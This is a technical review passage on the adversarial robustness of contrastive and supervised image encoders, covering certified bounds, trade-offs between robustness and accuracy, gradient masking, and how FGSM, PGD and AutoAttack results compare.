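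The worst case for a linear encoder has an exact formula, which *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives for two classes. If the encoder multiplies the image by a matrix V and the probe has a weight vector u, then Vᵀu lists the overall weight of each pixel value. An l∞ attack of radius ε can lower the correct class's lead by at most ε times the sum of those weights' absolute values. If the lead is 3 and the sum is 120, no attack with a radius below 0.025, or about 6.4/255, can change the prediction. A deep encoder has no such formula because its effective pixel weights change with the image.

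One way to get a guarantee for a deep encoder is to alter it slightly. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the encoder's unit-length features over many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. Let S measure how similar the noisy copies' features are to the clean image's, on a scale where 0 means opposite and 1 means identical. For noise of standard deviation σ and any change of l2 length up to ε, the cosine similarity between the attacked image's averaged features and the clean image's original features is at least

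2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With S = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, the similarity can't fall below about 0.57.

The guaranteed radii are small. For CLIP, an encoder trained contrastively to match images with their captions, the similarity was guaranteed to stay above 0.5 up to an average l2 radius of 0.118 at σ = 0.25. Spread evenly over the values of a 224-by-224 photograph, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about 0.08/255. At σ = 0.5, adding a trained denoiser before the encoder and a correction module after it raised the average radius from 0.101 to 0.455.

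A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and doesn't by itself guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. Xia and colleagues derive a separate radius within which it does, which also depends on how far the top class leads the others. Their guarantees apply to the smoothed encoder, not the original, and they estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

The proof also covers far fewer images than the attacks fail on. For CLIP with the added modules and σ = 0.5, it covers 0.8% of images at a radius of 0.75. Yet even at a radius of 2, a version of PGD that adapts its step size failed to push the similarity below 0.5 for 98% of images. The true robustness lies between these two results.

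### How loose the bounds are in practice

Nern and colleagues tested their theorems on two encoders from RobustBench, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and one on ImageNet. Both had been adversarially trained with labels, so the tests give no direct evidence about contrastive encoders. They trained the probes on clean images from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). The attack radius was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

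The scaled loss gap in the table is the measured loss gap divided by 2 · R(W). The first theorem implies that the scaled gap can't exceed the average displacement.

| Encoder and task | Scaled loss gap | Average displacement | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Images meeting the safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
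| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

In the first row, the first bound is about 12 times the measured rise in loss. R(W) was 4.4, so the bound is 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6, and the measured rise was 0.74. A classifier that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so a limit of 8.6 rules out very little.

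The second theorem is also conservative. PGD changed no prediction that met the condition, but many images that did not meet it also survived PGD. In the first row, 42.2% of images survived and 13.4% met the condition. A second table in the paper gives the share meeting the condition as 11.3%, and the Fashion-MNIST share as 4.6% instead of 10.1%, for what appears to be the same setting. Both theorems assume that the features move in the direction most harmful to the probe, but even the strongest embedding attack need not move them that way.

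Nern and colleagues suggest using the average displacement to predict how well robustness will transfer to a new dataset. For the ImageNet encoder, it ranks the three tasks correctly by loss gap. But the relation is uneven. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels a side instead of 256 lowered the displacement only from 15.7 to 12.7, but raised adversarial accuracy from 16% to 57%. Displacements also aren't directly comparable between encoders, because the encoders' features differ in scale.

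The first theorem also gives a reason to keep W small. Nern and colleagues retrained the probes with a penalty on large weights. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, R(W) fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the loss gap fell from 0.74 to 0.46. For transfer from ImageNet, the loss gap fell from 4.14 to 3.57 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 0.14 on Intel Image. A smaller loss gap is weak evidence of better adversarial accuracy, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor usually narrows the gap without changing any predictions.

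### Probing and full fine-tuning

The theorems also apply to a fine-tuned network, but fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a displacement measured beforehand is out of date. Nern and colleagues compared a linear probe with full fine-tuning and with a two-stage method that trains a probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then adversarial accuracy.

| Encoder and task | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
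|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

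Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder removed most of its robustness on two of the three tasks. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average displacement from 0.98 to 8.93. By contrast, the ImageNet encoder's frozen features were already unstable on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and fine-tuning lowered their displacement. Freezing an encoder therefore preserves robustness only if its features are stable on the new images. The radii differ by a factor of eight, so the top and bottom halves of the table aren't directly comparable.

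### What pretraining passes on

The two theorems don't determine whether contrastive pretraining produces stable features. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies that question in a simplified mathematical model. Each input has d underlying features, of which only about k are active (nonzero), and k is much smaller than d. A two-layer network sees a rotated, noisy version of these features, and each hidden unit passes on its input only if the input is strong enough to cross a threshold.

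Robustness depends mainly on whether each hidden unit responds to one feature or to a mixture. Suppose each unit has a threshold of 0.5, and an input has feature 1 equal to 1 and feature 2 equal to 0. An attacker raises feature 2 to 0.1. A unit that responds only to feature 2 receives 0.1 and outputs 0. A unit that adds the two features receives 1.1 and passes on the full amount, including the attacker's 0.1, because feature 1 has already pushed it over the threshold. Xing and colleagues call a network purified when each unit has learned a single feature.

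They prove that some networks that minimise the clean contrastive loss are unpurified, and that a classifier trained on their features loses much more under attack than one trained on purified features. They also prove that if a network minimises the adversarial pretraining loss and is fully purified, a classifier trained on its features using only clean data is also robust, and its loss under attack rises in proportion to ε√k. In the supervised version of their model, mixing m features per unit can raise this to the order of ε√(mk), so 16 features per unit would make it about four times as large.

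The first part shows that clean contrastive training can leave the downstream classifier fragile, but not that it always does. The second part assumes full purification, which real training may not reach. The model also simplifies contrastive learning considerably. The loss measures how well pairs of inputs are classified as matching or not, the last layer is a fixed function of the first, and the attack is a single gradient step with an l2 limit. The proof does not use the even spread of contrastive features over a sphere, which has been proposed as a separate cause of fragility.

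In this model, the pressure to purify features comes almost entirely from negative pairs. The contrastive score multiplies the two inputs' features together. If an attacker activates an inactive feature in one view of an image, that feature is still zero in the other view, so their product is zero. In a different image, the feature may be active, and then the score changes. Xing and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 1,000 features, about ten of them active at a time. As each unit mixed more features, the adversarial loss rose for negative pairs and barely changed for positive ones.

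A ResNet-18 was tested on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. With adversarial contrastive pretraining, a standard probe had 83.1% natural accuracy and 39.3% adversarial accuracy, while an adversarial probe had 80.7% natural accuracy and 46.2% adversarial accuracy. With clean pretraining, a standard probe had 95.5% natural accuracy and 0.1% adversarial accuracy, but it is unclear from the results table whether that pretraining was contrastive or supervised. These results are consistent with the theory that robustness passes from the encoder to the probe, but the experiment didn't test the theory's assumptions.

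Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, connected contrastive loss to the downstream loss more directly. Their theorem uses an adversarial contrastive loss, in which the positive pair is a clean image and its attacked copy:

adversarial loss − natural loss ≤ M · √(2 − 2τ(ln(N + 1) − L))

Here L is the adversarial contrastive loss, τ is the temperature, N is the number of negatives, and M limits how fast the classifier's loss can change as the features move. The square root represents the distance the features move, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. With τ = 0.5, N = 510 and L = 5, the classifier's loss can rise by at most about 0.87M. Ordinary contrastive training gives no such guarantee, because it pulls together the features of crops and recoloured copies of an image, which don't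 include the worst perturbation within the radius.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a similar result for simplified transformers that read clean labelled examples of a new task and classify a new input without changing their weights. A sufficiently deep model approaches the best possible robustness on each new task after adversarial pretraining, but cannot after standard pretraining, even with unlimited pretraining tasks and examples. Adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy in this setting even with unlimited data.

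### Natural error and boundary error

The question of whether robustness must cost natural accuracy applies to all classifiers, including probes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split adversarial error into two parts:

adversarial error = natural error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. A probe with 90% natural accuracy and 45% adversarial accuracy has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 45%, which add up to an adversarial error of 55%.

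This equation holds for every classifier and doesn't by itself imply a trade-off between the two parts, but Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where lowering one raises the other. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so its adversarial error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its adversarial error is 50%.

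Their training method, TRADES, minimises a loss with one term for each part. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs, and the second penalises differences between the outputs for a clean input and its attacked copy. A weight on the second term sets the balance between the two, and changing it in the strip example moves the solution from one classifier to the other.

### A task in which accuracy rules out robustness

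Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that on some data no classifier can have both very high natural accuracy and high adversarial accuracy. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is y times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

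Each weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the average of them all predicts it accurately. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average is centred on +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η = 0.06 can swap those two centres, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9% of the time, even though the change is small compared with the noise in any single feature.

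With p = 0.95, the first feature is right for 95% of inputs, and the attack is too small to change its sign. The attack does make a positive input's weak features look negative, so a positive input whose first feature is right ends up looking exactly like a natural negative input whose first feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, and if that label is positive, it gets the attacked input right and the natural one wrong.

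Natural inputs with a wrong first feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy can afford errors on 1% of the data, which is at most a fifth of that 5%. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose first feature is right. These make up 95% of all attacked inputs, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. The remaining 5% of attacked inputs can't raise the limit, because getting them right costs more natural accuracy. In general,

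adversarial accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × natural error

At 96% natural accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the first feature.

The result holds for any classifier and any amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved a version for linear classifiers that resembles choosing between a standard and an adversarially trained probe. When the weak features are slightly more informative, training a linear classifier on clean data gives accuracy above 99% on clean inputs and below 1% on attacked inputs. Training it on attacked data gives 95% on both when p = 0.95. They found a similar pattern on photographs, but the training method can also cause measured trade-offs.

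### Well-separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that standard image datasets don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. An attack smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the cat class stays less than r away and every other class stays more than r away. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks smaller than r.

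Yang and colleagues then measured the l∞ distances in four datasets, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
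| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, every distance is more than twice the attack radius, as the argument requires. The data of Tsipras and colleagues violate this assumption, because the random noise lets the two classes overlap. The alternating strips also violate it, because they touch.

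The separation argument also has a gap, because the theorem covers all images the source could produce, while the measurements cover only existing datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that closer pairs of images from different classes must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. The theorem also proves only that a suitable classifier exists, and its nearest-class rule requires the full set of possible images, which nobody has.

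They attribute the trade-off seen in practice largely to poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, an adversarially trained network reached about 93% adversarial accuracy on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout (switching off random units during training) to one version of TRADES raised test adversarial accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left natural accuracy almost unchanged. This supports their explanation, although natural accuracy was still about nine points below that of an ordinary network.

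Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a compatible result for two-class problems without assuming separated classes. They show that if the choice of classifier is flexible enough, the distance between a robust classifier's decision regions and those of the most accurate possible classifier is at most order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the latter regions are. This distance is measured in input space and is not a percentage of misclassified images. They contrast their result with earlier work that found robustness and accuracy incompatible for simpler families of classifiers.

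Linear probes on a frozen encoder are a restricted family of classifiers. A probe can't restore a separation that the encoder has lost, even if the original images are far apart. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Xing and colleagues, an adversarial probe reached only 47.7% natural and 10.9% adversarial accuracy on an encoder with clean pretraining, compared with 80.7% and 46.2% after adversarial contrastive pretraining. The images and the perturbation radius were the same, so the difference came from the features.

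## Attacking the same encoder with one step, many steps and several attacks

The same encoder can appear robust under one attack and show no robustness under another. Gupta and colleagues pretrained SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10, attacked classifiers built on them and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Attack | l∞ radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.7% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 26.8% |
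| FGSM | 16/255 | 13.4% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 13.7% |
| AutoAttack | 2/255 | 4.3% |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 0.0% |

At a radius of 8/255, the classifier gets more than a quarter of the images right under FGSM and none under PGD. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on true robustness, so a result of zero needs no further testing. FGSM is a very weak attack on this encoder, doing only as much damage at 16/255 as AutoAttack does at 1/255.

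Attack settings also matter. One of the paper's tables lists SimCLR's accuracy under l2 PGD at a radius of 0.25 as 8.3%, and another lists it as 17.1%, although the natural accuracy is 92.7% in both. Different attack settings are a likely cause.

The choice of attack can also change which encoder looks better. Gupta and colleagues tested published ImageNet encoders at a radius of 0.25/255. Under FGSM, SimCLR had 24.3% accuracy and SwAV, which groups views into clusters instead of contrasting them, had 23.4%. Under PGD with 40 steps, SimCLR had 10.9% and SwAV had 11.7%. Under AutoAttack, SimCLR fell to 4.4%, about six points behind SwAV at 10.8%. The attack mattered much less for a DINO vision transformer, which had 58.4% accuracy under FGSM, 58.0% under PGD and 51.5% under AutoAttack.

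### Why one gradient step can mislead

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the slope of the loss at the clean image accurately predicts how the loss changes over the whole step. Suppose that a step of length t in the FGSM direction changes the loss by 3t − t². The slope at the start is 3, so a step of length 3 would raise the loss by 9 if the slope stayed constant. Because the slope falls along the way, that step leaves the loss unchanged, whereas a step of length 1.5 would raise it by 2.25. This change in slope is called curvature, and PGD handles it better because its steps are smaller.

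Training on one-step adversarial examples can make the curvature worse. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared the perturbations that one-step and multi-step attacks produced on an ordinary Inception v3 network and on one that Kurakin and others had trained this way in earlier work. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, so the one-step attack had a clear but poor direction to follow.

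Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the adversarially trained network with images computed on a different network, Inception v4. These raised its error rate to 36.3%, while a one-step attack using the network's own gradients raised it to only 26.6%. On the ordinary Inception v3, the attack using the network's own gradients was far stronger, with an error rate of 69.6% compared with 43.8% for the images from Inception v4. The adversarially trained network had partly learned to weaken the one-step attack instead of resisting it.

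Tramèr and colleagues made one-step attacks stronger by taking a small random step away from the image before calculating the gradient, which moved the attack out of the sharply curved region. At the same total radius, this attack beat plain FGSM on networks trained with and without adversarial examples.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients are of little use for finding them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

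Masking has several causes and can be unintentional. Rounding inside a network can make the gradient wrong or undefined. Random layers give a different gradient each time, and very long chains of calculation can make the gradient tiny or enormous.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a large difference between one-step attacks and other attacks as a further sign of masking, because it suggests that the gradient at the image points in an unhelpful direction. The SimCLR encoder shows this sign at 8/255, but PGD, which also follows gradients, succeeds on every image. A large gap between FGSM and PGD can therefore come from ordinary curvature over a large radius. Masking is more serious when it also defeats PGD, because the published accuracy is then too high.

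### Checking whether PGD has failed

Kim, Tack and Hwang pretrained their encoder, RoCL, on attacked images. With a standard probe on a ResNet-18, its accuracy was 40.27% after 20 PGD steps, 39.80% after 40 and 39.74% after 100, all at 8/255. Their own SimCLR encoder scored only 0.63% under PGD.

Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of test. If doubling the number of steps makes the attack more successful, the original number was too small. They say attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million.

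If extra steps don't strengthen PGD, it may have found nearly the worst perturbation, or it may be stuck. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) lists two side effects of masked gradients: extra steps fail to strengthen an attack, and a larger radius stops helping the attacker. Telling these explanations apart requires other checks.

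Random restarts are one such check. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) tests a CIFAR-10 network pretrained with adversarial examples. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. That test covered only 1,000 images, so chance may account for part of the drop. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten starting points.

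Another check is to enlarge the radius. Accuracy should keep falling, because every perturbation allowed at a small radius is also allowed at a larger one. With an l∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so if a classifier still does better than guessing, the attack is faulty. RoCL's accuracy fell as expected, from 40.3% at 8/255 to 9.6% at the larger radius that Kim and colleagues tested.

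Black-box attacks, which do not use the network's gradients, provide a third kind of evidence. An attacker can compute adversarial images on a similar network, estimate the gradient from changes in the class scores, or try many random perturbations. These methods should do worse than PGD, and Athalye and colleagues say that even 100,000 random points within the radius should not reveal adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Kim and colleagues tested RoCL on images computed on two other adversarially trained networks. It classified 66.8% of one set and 77.3% of the other correctly, compared with 40.3% under PGD, so this test showed no sign of gradient masking.

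RoCL passed the tests that Kim and colleagues ran, but it did much worse under AutoAttack when the 2021 study on preserving robustness retested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The study compared RoCL with three other ResNet-18 encoders, all with standard probes. Two of the others, ACL and AdvCL (the study's own method), also use adversarial contrastive pretraining.

| Encoder | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
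|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 39.5% | 28.4% | 11.2 points |
| ACL | 42.9% | 39.1% | 3.7 points |
| AdvCL | 50.5% | 42.6% | 7.9 points |
| Supervised adversarial training | 44.4% | 42.2% | 2.2 points |

AdvCL, which trains without labels, leads supervised adversarial training by 6.1 points under PGD but only 0.4 points under AutoAttack. The PGD results alone would make AdvCL look clearly more robust.

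RoCL does not show a large drop in every test. Gupta and colleagues measured 43.6% accuracy under PGD and 40.8% under AutoAttack for a RoCL encoder with the same PGD accuracy as Kim's ResNet-50. In the 2021 study, adversarial fine-tuning of the whole ResNet-18 reduced the difference to 3.5 points. The error in a PGD result thus depends on the encoder and on what researchers train on top of it.

AutoAttack may do better because it also steers images toward particular wrong classes. Ordinary PGD is designed only to raise the loss on the correct class, and Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn can work better. The retest gives only AutoAttack's overall result, so we can't tell which of its four attacks made the difference.

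Combining attacks also helps because an attacker needs only one success per image. Suppose PGD fools the classifier on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another attack fools it on images 41 to 75. PGD alone leaves 40% accuracy and the other attack leaves 65%, but together they leave 25%.

### Margin slack, shortfall and drift

Running every check on every encoder takes a lot of computation. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* tests whether results from a short attack can be used to identify which encoders would do much worse under a long one. It uses linear probes trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

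The method follows the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the score of its closest rival on the clean image. The rival stays the same throughout. For each image that the probe classifies correctly, the researchers record four numbers:

- M, the margin on the clean image;
- L, the largest drop in the margin that the gradient at the clean image predicts within the radius;
- D₁, the actual drop after one full-size step;
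- Dₖ, the largest drop that the study finds with k-step PGD or the single step.

For an l2 attack, L is the radius times the l2 length of the margin's gradient. For an l∞ attack, it is the radius times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The one-step attack resembles FGSM but lowers the margin directly instead of raising the cross-entropy loss. The l2 version also uses the gradient instead of its sign.

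Dividing by L gives three quantities:

margin slack: λ = M / L

one-step shortfall: κ = (L − D₁) / L

drift: ρ = (Dₖ − D₁) / L

Margin slack compares the starting margin with the drop predicted from the gradient. Shortfall is how far the drop from a single step falls below that prediction. Drift is the additional drop that PGD causes beyond the single step. It can't be negative, because the single step is one of the candidates for Dₖ.

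After PGD, the remaining margin is M − Dₖ. Adding and subtracting L and D₁ gives

M − Dₖ = M − L + (L − D₁) − (Dₖ − D₁)

Dividing each term by L turns the right-hand side into λ − 1 + κ − ρ. The remaining margin in units of L is therefore

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

The probe still classifies the attacked image correctly if m is positive. Because every term is a ratio, multiplying all the probe's scores by a constant does not change m. This makes it easier to compare probes trained on different encoders.

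Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and the predicted drop from the gradient is 1.5, while the single step lowers the margin by 1.2 and PGD lowers it by 2.1. Then λ = 2/1.5 = 1.33, κ = 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The single step leaves a margin of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the image is still classified correctly. For PGD, m = 1.33 + 0.2 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.07. Multiplying by L = 1.5 gives a margin of −0.1, so the rival class now scores higher than the correct one.

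Only ρ changes when the attack gets more steps, since λ and κ depend on the clean image and the single step. Two images can therefore have the same margin after ten steps but may respond very differently to further steps. If both have λ = 1.3, one with κ = ρ = 0.1 and one with κ = ρ = 0.8 both end up with m = 0.3. In the second case, the single step greatly understated the danger, and PGD has already done a lot of extra damage and may well do more with more steps.

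### Results for 42 encoders

The main test used an l2 radius of 0.25. For each encoder, the study measured the survival rate, the share of correctly classified images whose margin stayed positive under attack. It then compared PGD-10 with PGD-200.

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained with labels, had a survival rate of 60.1% under PGD-10 and 8.4% under PGD-200. The survival rate of DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only 2.0 points between the same two attacks. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points.

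The PGD-10 survival rate did not predict which encoders these would be. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where +1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. For the median drift after ten steps, the correlation was +0.811. Without the division by L, the extra damage from PGD had a correlation of only +0.580.

If a laboratory can run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 encoders, choosing those with the largest drift finds 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing those with the highest PGD-10 survival finds five, and choosing at random would find 4.5 on average. Running the long attack on fewer encoders could save a lot of GPU time, because the study recorded 2.15 GPU-hours for the short attack and 41.03 for the long one.

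The pattern also held for 11 more encoders, with a correlation of +0.882, and for l∞ attacks at 0.375/255, with a correlation of +0.819. When any wrong class could become the rival, the correlation was +0.797. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one norm or on keeping the rival fixed.

The researchers also ran Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This attack succeeds if the image is assigned to any wrong class. The table shows how often images were still classified correctly for each of five encoders.

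| Encoder | Median drift | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.19 | 60.7% | 58.0% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 45.0% | 32.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 21.2% | 7.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.50 | 55.5% | 28.0% |

ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network trained with labels, is 10.5 points ahead of DINO ResNet-50 after ten steps but 4.2 points behind after 100.

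Drift appears to measure how much PGD gains by turning away from its initial direction. The researchers saved the perturbations for 600 images from six encoders and split each into a part along the gradient at the clean image and a part perpendicular to it. The extra damage from the perpendicular part had a rank correlation of +0.982 with drift. In an encoder with high drift, the most damaging perturbations therefore lie in directions that the gradient at the clean image does not reveal.

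Images that survive a long attack are more likely to break under a longer one if their shortfall and drift are both high. Among images that had survived PGD-200 across five encoders, PGD-500 broke 79 of the 283 (27.9%) with high values of both and none of the 478 with low values of both. A comparison that matched images by margin slack and by the difference between ρ and κ gave a result in the same direction, but it involved only 30 images from one encoder.

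An image needs a sufficient margin to be robust, even when drift is low. The study fine-tuned a Swin-B transformer with two methods, both of which train small added layers. One method, which flattens the loss, reduced drift by about 1.0 and margin slack by 0.6, and raised survival under PGD-50 by 7.5 points. The other, designed to preserve margin slack, reduced drift by only about 0.5 but raised survival by 25.7 points. Four encoders already trained for robustness lost nothing between PGD-10 and PGD-200, mainly because they had much more margin slack than ordinary versions. RoCL's nearly flat results might have a similar explanation, but the study did not test RoCL.

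The findings apply to much smaller perturbations than the usual 8/255. An l2 radius of 0.25, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, changes each value by about 0.16/255. The radii are small because the encoders fail too quickly at larger ones. After ten steps at an l∞ radius of 1/255, the median survival rate was only 6.2%, which left little further loss to predict, and the correlation between drift and later loss fell to +0.388.

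The evidence for contrastive encoders is also limited. Only four of the 42 encoders, the CLIP models, are contrastive, and they learned from images paired with captions. Two of them had survival rates below 5% under PGD-50. The set includes no SimCLR or MoCo model, and DINO and DINOv2 use no negative pairs. All the main results come from the same 994 images, and because related encoders tend to behave alike, the 95% confidence interval for the main correlation is wide, from +0.42 to +0.95. Drift is a promising way to choose which contrastive encoders need a longer attack, but it still needs testing on SimCLR and similar models.

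### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM takes little compute, and the errors it finds are real. If it already brings accuracy close to zero, a stronger attack can't lower accuracy much further. High accuracy under FGSM is only weak evidence of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM as the only attack.

Comparing FGSM with PGD also helps check that PGD is working. PGD takes many steps, so it should do more damage than FGSM, which takes one. If it does less, the code may contain a mistake, the step size may be too large or the search may be stuck. Such failures are easier to find by comparing the two attacks image by image than by comparing average accuracies.

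FGSM is also useful for rough screening. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* found that accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under AutoAttack were correlated for networks that did not mask their gradients. The exceptions were two networks trained on one-step attacks at 16/255 and one trained with clipped gradients. A correlation across many networks isn't enough to rank two with similar robustness, as the reversal between SimCLR and SwAV shows. The drop in accuracy under FGSM is also needed, along with PGD-10 results, to calculate drift.

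Gupta and colleagues defend FGSM for a different reason. They argue that a weak attack is the best way to verify their claim that contrastive encoders are more sensitive than supervised ones, because PGD at 8/255 reduces the accuracy of both to zero. But a smaller radius solves that problem without a weaker attack. AutoAttack at 1/255 leaves SimCLR with 13.7% accuracy, which is enough to compare it with other encoders. FGSM at a large radius is harder to interpret, since an encoder can score well just because its loss is sharply curved, even if a much smaller perturbation would fool it.

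## Training contrastive and supervised encoders under matched conditions

Published encoders often differ in architecture, augmentations and training length as well as training loss. To isolate the effect of the loss, Gupta and colleagues trained their own encoders from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every encoder was a ResNet-50 trained for 1,000 epochs, and the results are averages over five training runs.

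### Three losses on CIFAR

One encoder was trained with cross-entropy, the standard supervised loss, and another with SimCLR's contrastive loss, which uses no labels. A third was trained with the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which resembles SimCLR's loss but uses labels to choose the pairs, so it pulls together the representations of images from the same class and pushes apart only those of images from different classes. All three encoders used the same augmentations, except that the colour changes were weaker for cross-entropy.

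| Dataset and loss | Natural | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SupCon | 95.5% | 38.8% | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 74.9% | 14.3% | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-100, SupCon | 76.3% | 12.6% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 68.9% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 8.7% |

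SimCLR had the lowest accuracy and the largest relative drop under every attack on both datasets, including PGD with l1 and l2 limits. Under FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the relative drop was 71% for SimCLR, 69% for cross-entropy and 59% for SupCon. Under AutoAttack it was 85%, 81% and 75%. SimCLR's drop was therefore closer to cross-entropy's than to SupCon's under both attacks. None of these encoders is robust by the usual standard, and PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of both SimCLR and SupCon to 0.0%.

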